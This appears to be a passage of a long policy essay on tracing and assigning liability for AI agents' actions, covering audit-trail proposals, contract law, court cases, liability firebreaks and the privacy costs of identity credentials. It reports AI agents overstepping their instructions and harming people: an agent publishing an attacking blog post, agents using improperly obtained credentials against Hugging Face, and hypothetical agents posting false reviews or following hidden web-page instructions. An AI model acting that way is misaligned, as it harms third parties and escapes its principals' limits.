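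A valid signature may also fail to identify the person behind an agent. MJ Rathbun's operator could have published a Web Bot Auth key on the agent's own website and signed every request correctly, but anyone who followed the signature would have reached only the agent's blog.

Flanagan asks why a service wants to identify an agent. A service can offer agents a faster page knowing only that the visitor is an agent, but to decide who is liable for a mistake, it needs to know which parties were involved, what authority each had and what each did. A signature on the request provides only a small part of that information.

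### The proposal for a common audit trail

The IETF is considering whether to work on the missing records, in an effort called AUDIT. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) argues that existing logs and login systems each capture part of what happens but give companies no common way to connect the parts. For example, an airline may be able to prove that it issued a ticket but not link the sale to the customer's request.

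Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft proposes four types of record. The third column applies them to the flight, with details invented for illustration.

| Record | What it captures | The flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, replies, approvals and refusals | The customer asks for a cheap fare |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and within what limits | The customer's agent lets the agency's agent spend up to 300 euros, economy class only |
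| Authorization transition | Changes in permission over time | The customer raises the limit to 900 euros |
| Action | What happened where the action took effect | The airline's system issues a business-class ticket for 850 euros |

All four share an identifier, so an auditor can put them in order. Here the higher limit covers the price, but the customer never dropped the economy-class condition. The auditor would next check whether the agency's agent included that condition when it delegated to the airline's agent. If it didn't, the agency probably made the mistake. If it did, the auditor would suspect the airline instead.

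Each participant would record its own part, and the service that receives the final request would record it as it arrived, not as the agent described it. So an agent could not hide a purchase just by leaving it out of its own log. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want someone independent of the agent to store the records, because an operator that keeps the only copy can change it before a dispute.

Two optional tools would strengthen the records. Attestation provides evidence of which software made a record and how it was configured at the time. A transparency log is a list that its operator can add to but not rewrite, so nobody can later deny that a registered record existed. The log can't establish that the record was true. As in AULA, exposing a false record requires comparing it with the other side's account.

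The draft also allows a cheaper arrangement, in which each agent's operator keeps its own store and sends copies to the operator on the other side. This resembles the duplicate records in the five-hop example. It would be easier to introduce because it uses the agents' existing connections, but it would require more trust in the operators.

AUDIT is meant for finding out afterwards what went wrong. The customer might use it to win a refund, but it would not have stopped the airline from selling the ticket.

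The proposal has moved slowly. In May 2026 its supporters asked for an introductory session at the IETF's July meeting, hoping to form a working group, and expected about 100 people to attend. The IETF declined the request on 6 July without giving a reason, according to the request's public history and Kühlewind's page. Lack of interest in agents is unlikely to be the reason, since three of the five introductory sessions the IETF held that month were about how AI agents communicate and coordinate.

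AUDIT got its session in San Francisco in November, as Flanagan confirms. The IETF's agenda set aside 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and excluded presentations of draft solutions. The outcome remains unclear, and no decision to create a working group seems to have followed by early December. The IETF's steering group has to approve any new working group. Even if approval comes soon, the group would still have to agree on a record format, and companies would have to adopt it.

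### Refusing agents that arrive without credentials

Supporters of signed chains respond to most of these gaps by arguing that a service can turn away an agent that has no credential instead of tracing it. If enough services did this, operators would have to use credentials to get anything done, and each service could refuse a chain with a missing link.

This works best for payments. An agent can buy something only if a shop accepts the order and a payment company moves the money. Either can refuse, and both have a reason to, since they may have to bear the loss from a fraud. A few large payment companies can set rules for thousands of shops, so one decision by a company like Visa could change what most shopping agents have to present.

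Even there, a shop that refuses agents without credentials will lose many visits until most agents have them. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 visits a day from agents that identify themselves as software, and one in thirty signs its requests. If the shop refused the rest, it would lose 967 visits, most of them probably from honest customers. If 90% signed, it would lose only 100. Shops that act early lose the most business, which is a good reason for payment companies to act first. Some of the refused agents would also come back through their owners' browsers, where the shop might not recognise them as agents.

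Refusing an agent works less well where anyone can post. Shambaugh closed MJ Rathbun's request because Matplotlib's policy required a human and the agent had none to offer. That kept the code out of the library, but the harm came from a blog post, which the agent could publish without anyone's approval. If GitHub had required a credential to open an account, the operator could have moved the blog to another host, or opened the account personally and handed it to the agent. To close off every route, every place where people can publish would have to check every writer, human or not.

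A direct attack doesn't depend on the victim's permission, because an intruder looks for a way around the check or uses a credential stolen from someone who would pass it. Hugging Face's systems required credentials, but OpenAI's agents had obtained some. A rule against agents without credentials doesn't stop an agent that has a real credential it shouldn't have.

Suppliers could still hinder some agents earlier. MJ Rathbun's operator relied on several model providers, and any of them could have required a verified name. But Shambaugh points out that open models already run on people's own computers, where no provider can refuse service. He wants laws on identifying agents and tracing their ownership, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. Platforms could do this for agents that need an account, but an agent that runs on its owner's computer and publishes on its owner's server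 wouldn't need one.

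## Does identifying a person make that person answerable?

Even if an investigation succeeds where the search for MJ Rathbun's operator failed, and the stranger in the June fraud learns the woman's name and address, she can still refuse to pay. To make her pay, the stranger needs a court to treat the agent's listing as her act and, for some kinds of claim, to find that she was at fault. The court must then be able to collect the money from her.

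### Contracts that nobody read

American law on automated contracts is older than AI agents. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and a party may prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works. UETA treats software as a tool, so if a shopkeeper programs a computer to reorder stock when supplies run low, the order is the shopkeeper's act, just as if the shopkeeper had typed it.

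The Massachusetts Legislature's version of *Section 14* allows two agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". It also allows a human and an agent to form one.

So the woman probably had a contract with the stranger, even if she never saw the listing. A seller who takes the money and delivers nothing has generally broken the contract, so the stranger wouldn't need to prove that she was at fault. That makes the June fraud one of the legally easier cases.

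She could still argue that the listing wasn't her act because someone had hijacked the agent. Maria could likewise argue that booking the 120-euro ticket wasn't her act because a thief had used her phone. Under UETA, her signed delegation chain is evidence against her, but she may rebut it with proof of fraud or forgery, which would be hard to find.

UETA also has a rule for slips, but it covers only those a person makes while dealing with someone else's agent. If Maria types "10 tickets" instead of "1" and the railway's agent gives her no chance to correct the mistake, she can cancel, provided she reports the error promptly, returns what she received and has not benefited from it. If her own agent orders ten tickets instead of one, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is usually less generous.

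### The UN's model law

In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, approved a model law on contracts that automated systems make or carry out. It has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute what an automated system does. If they haven't agreed, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A court would consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The action can be attributed to a person who didn't know about the individual steps, and an unexpected result alone doesn't prevent this.

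UNCITRAL's guide to the law distinguishes attribution from liability. Article 7 links an output to a person instead of to the machine, but it doesn't settle what that person is liable for. It also doesn't establish who was logged in, so a court would still need other evidence to rule out a hijacked account.

Article 8, an optional provision, covers unexpected actions. Suppose the woman's agent offers a 300-euro table for 3 euros. The buyer could not hold her to that price if she could not reasonably have expected the offer and the buyer knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. At 250 euros, a buyer would have no reason to be suspicious, so the sale would stand. Article 8 would not have helped her in June, because both the table and its price looked ordinary to the stranger.

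An agreement between the parties takes priority, so much will depend on standard terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains some for businesses, but the May version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal issued the best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the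 chatbot had linked to, excluded requests made after travel.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website and saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another.

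That settled attribution, but Moffatt also had to show fault. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Moffatt proved all four. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada was not going to disappear, and Moffatt could enforce the order through a provincial court.

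*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision on facts that favored the claimant. The airline ran the chatbot on its own site, so nobody had to work out whose it was. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal found carelessness without examining how it was built or tested. A company that brought its test records might have a better chance of defending itself. The decision gives little guidance on an agent that one company built, another company runs and a customer has sent to act on third parties' websites.

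### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Some victims have no contract with anyone involved. Suppose the woman told her agent only to sell her furniture, but it posted false reviews accusing a rival seller of dealing in stolen goods, and the rival lost 2,000 euros of business.

If a careless employee had done this at work, the employer would generally have to pay, even after taking every care. That rule is hard to apply to software, because an agent isn't a legal person and can't be negligent. The rival may therefore have to show that the woman herself was careless in choosing the agent, giving it access, instructing it or supervising it. California's negligence rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, makes people answerable for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill".

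One common way to judge ordinary care comes from an American judge, Learned Hand, who in 1947 compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Failing to take the precaution is careless if:

*cost of precaution < chance of harm × size of harm*

If the agent had a 1% chance of causing 2,000 euros of damage with false reviews, the expected harm was 20 euros. Switching off its ability to post reviews would have taken a minute, so she should have done it. Reading several hundred messages a month in case one contained an accusation would have taken time worth far more than 20 euros, so on this test she had no duty to do that.

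She might reply that nobody could have predicted the reviews. Blycha and colleagues think this defence is weakening. Courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it happened was, and published incidents have put anyone who deploys an agent on notice that agents exceed their instructions. On this view, unpredictability is part of the risk a careful person plans for. After the MJ Rathbun incident, it is hard to claim that nobody could have expected an agent that can publish to attack somebody.

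### California's bar on the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

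The prohibition may be less powerful than that. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes it as "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate. The law creates no new liability. The rival seller would still have to prove carelessness, and the woman could still dispute causation and foreseeability or present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. She could not argue that the agent did it on its own, but she could argue that she had no way of foreseeing that it would do this. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments.

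The exception for other people's fault may encourage companies to blame their customers. A company that can no longer blame its software has more reason to blame a person, and the customer who clicked "approve" is often the easiest to find.

### Blame without control

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it. When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict what it will do, so there may be nobody who deserves the blame for some harms, a problem he called the "responsibility gap".

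Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents in highly automated systems, worried about the opposite outcome, in which the nearest human is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the human absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

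The law can close Matthias's gap without deciding who deserves blame. Under strict liability, a person pays for certain harms however careful they were, as someone who uses explosives does. Blycha and colleagues say that whether courts or legislators should extend this to people who deploy agents is "a live legal question". They warn that liability on such a scale could discourage people from using agents if deployers can't practically manage or insure it. Strict liability for users would also create the crumple zone that worried Elish, because it would fall on the person with the least influence over how the model behaves.

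### Approving 200 requests a day

Omar runs a small online shop, and his agent asks permission before it changes a price, answers a complaint or gives a refund. He approves 200 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, that takes an hour and 40 minutes. If he gives each one five seconds, he finishes in 17 minutes.

Suppose one request in 1,000 would do serious harm. Over 250 working days, Omar would handle 50,000 requests, and 50 of them would be harmful, about one a week. Even if he were careful and caught 90% of those, he would approve five. If he caught half, he would approve 25. The log would record each approval under his name. In court, the other side would show one of those requests without the thousands of harmless ones around it and ask him why he approved it.

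*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns against putting people into a chain of agents "merely to absorb liability". It cites research on alarm fatigue, which is much like the prompt fatigue that South and colleagues expect from too many permission requests. It also proposes letting routine steps through but making the human slow down for uncertain or unexpected ones, for example by asking for a written reason.

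If Omar's agent handled 190 of the requests within fixed limits and sent him the other ten, he could spend three minutes on each and finish in half an hour. His approval would then be much better evidence that he had made a decision.

Elish's objection only partly protects Omar. He had little real control over request 147, but he chose to give the agent access to refunds and had time to think about it. He could have capped refunds at 50 euros. It would be fairer to judge him on how he set up the agent than on a click that took five seconds. A court could also ask whether the operator gave him any setting that would have reduced the number of requests.

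### Firebreaks in a long chain

For agents that hire other agents, Tomašev and colleagues start from how liability passes along a chain of contracts. Suppose Omar's agent hires a delivery broker's agent, which hires a courier's agent, and the courier loses a parcel worth 400 euros. Omar has no contract with the courier, so he claims from his agent's provider, which claims from the broker, which claims from the courier. If the courier is bankrupt, the broker bears the loss, which is reasonable because the broker chose the courier.

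With three companies this is tolerable. In a longer chain, somebody in the middle may be insolvent or deny everything, and Omar can't be expected to investigate companies he has never heard of. The paper therefore proposes "liability firebreaks", points set in advance by contract at which an agent must do one of two things:

- accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, which in effect insures the user
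- stop and ask the human for fresh authority

The paper describes the agent as accepting liability, but software has no money of its own, so in practice the company that provides the agent would have to accept it. Firebreaks should be stricter for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email. The paper also suggests that signed payment mandates, like those in Google's AP2, could serve as a partial firebreak because they cap what a user can lose.

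If the broker accepted liability at a firebreak, Omar would need to prove only that it had done so and that the parcel never arrived. But the broker would charge for this. If one delivery in 500 went wrong at an average cost of 200 euros, the broker would need to charge 40 cents per delivery just to cover these losses.

The proposal's weak point is that stopping to ask Omar would cost the broker almost nothing. If he gives his agent 40 tasks a day and each one stops at five firebreaks, he will again get 200 requests a day. Companies would tend to choose the option that moves the risk to him, unless customers insisted on the other option or the law discouraged this one. One possible rule is that an approval shifts liability to the user only if the request gave the user the information and time to judge it.

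A firebreak is also a contract, so it binds only the companies that agreed to it. If the courier's delivery robot injures a pedestrian, she can still sue anyone whose carelessness contributed, including Omar. The broker might reimburse him afterwards, as it promised, but he would still have to defend the lawsuit.

### The user, the operator or the developer

The pedestrian, or the seller who lost business to false reviews, might have three parties to pursue. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

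| | What they could have prevented | Whether they can pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Reckless instructions, needless access, missing spending limits | Often not | Cannot inspect or change how the model behaves |
| Operator | Weak defences against hidden instructions, missing limits, poor logs | Usually more than the user, though a start-up may have little | May be the same person as the user |
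| Model developer | A tendency to deceive or ignore limits that appears in many products | The largest companies can | Does not see every instruction and cannot recall a downloaded model |

Who should be liable depends on what went wrong. If the woman ordered the false reviews, she should be liable. If the agent was following instructions hidden in a malicious web page, the operator was better placed to prevent it, because one improvement to its software would protect every customer. For an operator with a million customers, a million-euro defence would cost one euro per customer, and no customer could build it alone. If the same model produces false accusations in products from ten different operators, the fault is probably in the model.

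For most agents that companies sell to the public, the operator looks like the best party to approach first. It sets the defaults, keeps the logs and has a contract with the user. American courts have shown some willingness to consider claims against a supplier, not only the user. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 let a claim proceed against a company that sold AI screening of job applicants. The claim was that the company had acted as the employer's agent in the legal sense.

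A court can also divide the loss. Suppose the damage is 10,000 euros and the judge assigns 20% of the fault to the user, 50% to the operator and 30% to the developer, but the user has only 1,000 euros. If each pays only their own share, the victim collects 9,000. If the law makes each liable for the whole amount, the victim can collect all 10,000 from the operator, which then has to recover what it can from the others. The second rule is better for victims, but it gives them a reason to sue whichever company is richest, even if that company contributed little to the harm.

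### Bills that would reach developers

Several American proposals from the autumn of 2026 would put more of the burden on developers. None is law.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted AI firms to owe a duty of care. Their draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including California's bar on the autonomy defence, depending on the wording. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators from both parties pushing to make users and makers of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

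The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would leave stronger state laws in place. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "civil penalties for violations" and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Civil penalties may make developers more careful, but they normally go to the government, so a victim who wants money still needs a right to sue, which Trahan's draft addresses.

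A rule that made developers liable to anyone their models harmed would fit the attack on Hugging Face well, because OpenAI had developed the models and was running the agents itself. Hugging Face would not have had to work out how much blame belonged to a customer. California's case against the OpenAI Foundation, filed on 16 November, will test whether existing law covers such conduct. California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety.

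Such a rule would fit the June fraud less well, because the developer would have to answer for an action that depended partly on the woman's sales target and the operator's settings, neither of which it chose. The rule could be even harsher on a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download, since someone might remove the safeguards before running it and the developer couldn't detect or prevent this. A legislator could reduce the developer's liability when another party has modified the model, but victims would then depend on finding that party.

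### When the person cannot or will not pay

Even a clear right to compensation may be worth little. Before legal costs, a victim can expect to recover:

*loss × chance of finding the person × chance of winning × chance of collecting*

Suppose the stranger lost 300 euros and has a 50% chance of finding the woman, a 90% chance of winning if he finds her, and a 20% chance of collecting if he wins. His claim is worth 27 euros on average. If better tracing raised the chance of finding her to 90%, the claim would be worth about 49 euros. If the chance of finding her stayed at 50% but the chance of collecting rose to 80%, it would be worth 108 euros. For a small loss, the victim can gain more from having a solvent party who must pay than from better tracing.

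A principal who lives abroad may be easy to name, but a judgment against her may be hard to enforce. The stranger could win in his own country and then have to ask a court in hers to enforce the judgment. Translation and a second lawyer could easily cost more than a table. Moffatt paid 125 dollars in fees, which the tribunal ordered the airline to refund, and the airline had a business in the same country. If a private individual overseas had run that chatbot, Moffatt could have won on the same reasoning and never been paid.

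If the principal is anonymous, American courts often let a victim sue an unnamed defendant and ask for orders that make companies disclose what they know about the defendant. This works if a hosting firm or payment company has a real name on file. Few people would sue over a loss of 300 euros. Suspending a pseudonymous account on a marketplace costs much less than a lawsuit, but it doesn't repay the victim.

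A principal without money can ignore a civil judgment, however strong the evidence. The victim then needs an operator, a marketplace or an insurer to cover the loss. Such a person can still go to prison for fraud, but fraud requires intent, so prosecutors would have to show that the woman ordered the listing or knew that the table did not exist. They would need her instructions to the agent, because neither her name on the account nor a signed permission to sell furniture would prove intent.

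## What traceability costs in privacy and access

A victim can make the person behind a pseudonym pay only if somebody can link the two. But a thief can steal that link, a government can demand it and a dishonest employee can sell it. Cryptography can't remove this conflict, because the stranger in the June fraud and a stalker would both want to know which woman is behind a certain pseudonym. It can only change how many parties have to agree, or fail, before the link is revealed.

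### Who holds the link

Suppose the marketplace knows the woman only by a pseudonym. Whether anyone can name her depends on who holds the link.

| | Nobody holds it | Two bodies each hold half | One body holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can name her | Only she can | Both bodies together | That body alone |
| What the stranger can get | Her suspension, but no name | Her name, if both agree | Her name, if that body agrees |
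| What a thief has to rob | Her phone | Both bodies | One body |
| What a government has to do | Find her some other way | Compel both | Compel one |

In the design by Adler and colleagues, nobody holds the link between a person's identity and their activity. With a bank account, the bank is the only party that holds this link, and an agent registry would be too if it kept its own records.

One body is the simplest to run and the easiest to rob. Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) argues that central stores of biometric data "will inevitably be breached". That is too strong for any single year, but the risk builds up. If a body has a 2% chance of a breach each year, its chance of at least one in ten years is:

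*1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18*

Splitting the link lowers this a good deal. Suppose a computer stores the woman's name as the number 4817 (a real name would make a much longer one). The issuer picks a random number, 2950, and gives it to a charity. It gives the difference, 1867, to a court office. Both file their numbers under her pseudonym. Together the numbers add up to 4817, but a thief who has only 1867 learns nothing, because the charity's number could be anything. (Sums above 9999 start again from zero.)

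A thief would now have to rob both bodies at some point in the ten years, which has a chance of 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%. The bodies can lower this risk by changing their halves every January. They agree on a new random number, which the charity adds to its half and the court office subtracts from its own. The halves still add up to 4817, but a half stolen before the change can't be combined with one stolen after it. The thief would have to rob both bodies in the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 0.4%.

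These figures assume that the two breaches are independent. If both bodies run the same faulty software, or answer to the same government, the split protects her much less. The issuer also sees her whole name before splitting it, so she has to trust the issuer to delete its copy.

The extra protection means fewer victims get a name, because either body can block a request by refusing it, losing its half or going out of business. If each body answers 90% of valid requests, and they fail independently, only 81% of valid requests produce a name.

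### The traveller with a job interview

Sealing the woman's name protects her less than it seems to, because an agent's requests reveal a lot about the person who sent it. In December 2026 Flanagan argued that these requests can show what people were trying to do, what constraints they were under and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Ordinary web tracking, by comparison, mostly shows which pages someone visited.

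Her example is a traveller who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. Data from a tracker that recorded only visits to airline sites would reveal that somebody might be flying, while data from one that recorded the instruction would reveal the illness, the budget and the plan to leave the job.

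No company involved needs all of that. The airline needs the dates, the payment and details of any medical help it has to arrange on board. Flanagan worries about who could piece the rest together, especially if services share identifiers that let them link one person's activities.

Using a different pseudonym at each service would not fully prevent this, because unusual constraints can be enough to identify a person. Suppose 10,000 people fly a route in one week, one in 100 has the traveller's condition, and one in 50 flies out and back on Thursday. If the condition and the travel day are unrelated, about two people fit both descriptions. An employer who knew about the condition and had approved a day off on Thursday could identify the traveller without a name.

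Some proposals for tracing agents would make the leak worse. An HDP record would contain the traveller's request, so anyone who could read the record would learn about the interview. Google's AP2 reveals less, since the shop sees only the conditions that concern it. An audit system could similarly give the airline a hash of the request and keep the text sealed unless there was a dispute.

Flanagan also points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it, and that identifying software as an agent doesn't have to identify its user. Some users rely on an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. A site that required every agent to give its user's name would ask these people for something it doesn't ask of other visitors.

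### Credentials for the bank but not for social media

DiResta describes a survey she carried out in November 2025 with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Over three-quarters of the Americans surveyed were willing to use credentials for finance or medicine, but only about a quarter were willing to use them for social media.

The survey had not been released when DiResta described it, and her essay doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap, since even with only 100 respondents the margin of error on each figure would be under ten points. A skewed sample or a leading question could still have affected the results, and people may act differently from how they answered when a site they like asks them for a credential.

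If the figures hold, support is weakest for social networks, where proponents have one of their best arguments because one person with a thousand agents can pass for a crowd. Banks, by contrast, already know their customers.

People also care who issues the credential. Sharma (2025), in *Verifying Humanness*, reports that interviewees preferred governments or local authorities as issuers for public services, and private companies with oversight for social media. One interviewee didn't want a government-issued credential for social media. Interview studies like this are small. *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust* (2025), for example, interviewed 23 people, 65% of whom had a background in technology.

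### From pension records to bank accounts

Critics warn that an identity system rarely keeps to its original purpose. The US Social Security number is the best example. According to DiResta, the government launched it in 1936 to keep records for Social Security payments, and printed on the card that it was not for identification. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the number in any new system that needed one. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, and in 1970 Congress required banks to collect it. Private companies also used it because it was convenient.

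The number's use spread without anyone having to plan it, because each new user found that nearly everyone already had a number and that using it was easier than inventing another. Because each person's number was the same everywhere, anyone with two sets of records could also match them.

A personhood credential would make it harder to match a person's accounts across services, since each service sees a different pseudonym. It would not stop more and more services from demanding the credential. In about three years, World has moved from showing that someone is a distinct human to confirming for banks and colleagues that a user is the person who enrolled.

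India's Aadhaar is better evidence that a credential can become unavoidable than that it can outgrow a narrow purpose. DiResta writes that Aadhaar was designed as a unique ID number and became a biometric system central to benefits, banking and insurance, but a unique number for every resident never had a narrow purpose. Proof of Talk, a conference organiser that reviewed identity schemes in September 2026, reports an official count of about 1.45 billion enrolments.

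Both examples are also well known because they spread, so we can't tell from them how often identity systems spread. Some systems are never launched. Proof of Talk notes that the United Kingdom scrapped a planned digital ID in July 2026, after nearly 3 million people signed a petition against it. Opponents stopped the ID before anyone depended on it, which is probably the easiest time to do so.

### Who gets shut out

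Every method of checking people works poorly for some of them. DiResta notes that some people have no eyes or hands to scan, that manual work wears down fingerprints, and that face recognition may become less reliable as people age. Document checks exclude people without papers. Schemes in which members vouch for one another disadvantage newcomers, dissidents and people with few friends.

The harm is greatest when people need the credential to get something they can't do without. In India, failed Aadhaar checks have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations and welfare payments. DiResta doesn't say how many, but if even one enrolment in 1,000 didn't work, 1.45 million people would be affected.

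An average failure rate can also hide who bears the failures. Suppose a check fails 1% of the time and families collect rations monthly. If failures are random, about 11% of families miss at least one ration in a year, and hardly any miss several. If the same worn fingerprints fail every time, 1% of families get nothing all year. The second outcome is far worse, but a ministry that looked only at the failure rate would not notice it because the rate is 1% in both cases.

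Private credentials exclude people mostly because few people have them. World said in April 2026 that it had verified nearly 18 million people in 160 countries, a figure that nobody has independently audited. That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a service that accepted only World IDs would turn away almost everyone. A service that gave holders better treatment would exclude nobody outright, but it might neglect its other customers if most had the credential.

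Other people could pass a check but refuse to, which may be sensible for someone hiding from a violent former partner. The campaign group Fight for the Future says in *ONLINE ID CHECKS = SURVEILLANCE AND CENSORSHIP* that the chat service Discord has locked critical functions for anyone unable or unwilling to provide a government ID, a face scan or financial information.

### What regulators decided about World

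World has had more trouble with regulators than any comparable scheme, largely over how it obtained people's consent. Kenya was the first country to suspend it, in August 2023, about a week after its launch (Meyer, 2023, *Kenya becomes the first country to suspend Sam Altman’s Worldcoin A.I.-crypto scheme*). In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the iris and face data of more than 300,000 people within seven days. According to Proof of Talk, the court found that World had skipped a required risk assessment and had obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency worth roughly 7,000 shillings.

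Spain temporarily banned World in March 2024. The announcement from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), *The Agency orders a precautionary measure*, cites complaints that World gave people too little information, collected data from minors and prevented users from withdrawing consent. In October 2025, after a seven-month investigation, Colombia's regulator ordered World to shut down its data processing there, DL News reported. World called this a preliminary ruling and said it would appeal. The next month, Thailand told World to stop scanning irises and delete its records, an order that affected about 1.2 million residents.

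The Bavarian regulator, which supervises World under EU law, issued the order with the widest consequences. In December 2024 the Spanish agency reported that Bavaria had ordered World to delete every iris code stored since the project began, because World had relied on the wrong legal basis for processing them. DL News also reported that the Bavarian regulator had told World to check users' IDs to make sure it wasn't scanning minors, even though the project is meant to let people prove they are human without showing an ID.

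World appealed the German order and wants the courts to decide whether its technology meets the EU's legal definition of anonymisation. If it does, EU data protection law would no longer apply to the iris codes, which would remove much of the case against storing them. But the system has to recognise the same eye when its owner returns for a second credential, and data that can single out a returning person are hard to call anonymous.

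World's newer system works much like the split of 4817. Several computers each hold a share of an iris code that looks meaningless on its own, and they jointly check whether the code is new. The company told the Spanish regulator that this allows verification without transferring or storing sensitive categories of personal data (AEPD, 2026). The regulator still issued a warning in February 2026 about World's planned return to Barcelona, though PPC Land notes that this was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law. World then postponed the launch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

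Like World, the identity company Yoti is having difficulties in Spain. It is withdrawing its app there while it appeals a 950,000-euro fine, according to Burt (2026), in *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security*.

These decisions mostly concern how companies collect biometric data, so they have little bearing on whether a pseudonym should be traceable. A personhood credential based on a passport would avoid the need for iris scans, but it would exclude people without passports.

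### The price of having no credentials

Checking nobody also harms people. In a survey of 4,682 American adults in spring 2026, Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 17% had lost money to a scam at some point, counting those who later got it back. DiResta argues that doing nothing leaves ordinary people to protect themselves. She mentions an employee of the engineering company Arup who sent criminals about $25.5 million after a video call with deepfakes of his finance chief and several colleagues.

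It is unclear how much credentials would reduce this fraud. Many scams arrive by phone or text, and scammers are usually distinct people who could each get a credential. Proof of personhood alone would not have prevented Arup's loss, because the employee needed to know who was really on the call.

The stronger argument is that services may demand full identification if they have no anonymous option. Adler and colleagues made this argument in 2024, noting that Chinese authorities had already proposed a national system connecting people's online activity to their legal identities. Discord's checks suggest that private companies can also move toward full identification, even without large numbers of AI agents.

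A credential's effect on privacy depends on what it replaces. An anonymous proof is a large improvement if a site would otherwise want a passport scan. But if a forum now asks for nothing, the proof is something new for members to hand over, and some of them will leave.

### How well the safeguards work

Having several issuers helps people who can't or won't use a particular method. A bricklayer with worn fingerprints could use a passport, and somebody who distrusts the government could use a private company. This works only if services accept more than one issuer. DiResta warns of a "personhood oligopoly", in which a few large issuers control access because, for example, a major payment platform insists on one of them. A rule requiring services to accept several issuers would be more useful than just having several available.

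Several issuers under one government may also fail together. According to Proof of Talk, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in August 2026 that an authoritarian government could press an issuer to cut off a user, and that an issuer could track each use of a credential. The issuer sees every visit if a service has to ask it whether a credential is still valid. A service can avoid this by downloading a complete list of cancelled credentials, because the issuer then sees only that somebody fetched the list.

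Asking for only the information needed requires somebody to decide what is needed. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets*, a 2026 study, suggests one way to do this. It asked 1,107 users and a group of experts about 14 credentials and a range of websites. Law experts picked the credentials that each kind of site needs, and experts in security, policy and ethics picked those it should never request. A regulator could turn the two lists into a rule, so that a furniture marketplace could ask whether a seller is an adult but not when she was born.

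Privacy rules for identity checks are easy to weaken in practice. EU countries are due to offer citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. In March the campaign group epicenter.works objected that certificates helping wallets detect excessive requests for data had become optional. Proof of Talk reports that an EU age-checking app had its zero-knowledge features switched off outside a demonstration version. A researcher also tricked the app into accepting the same "over 18" token repeatedly.

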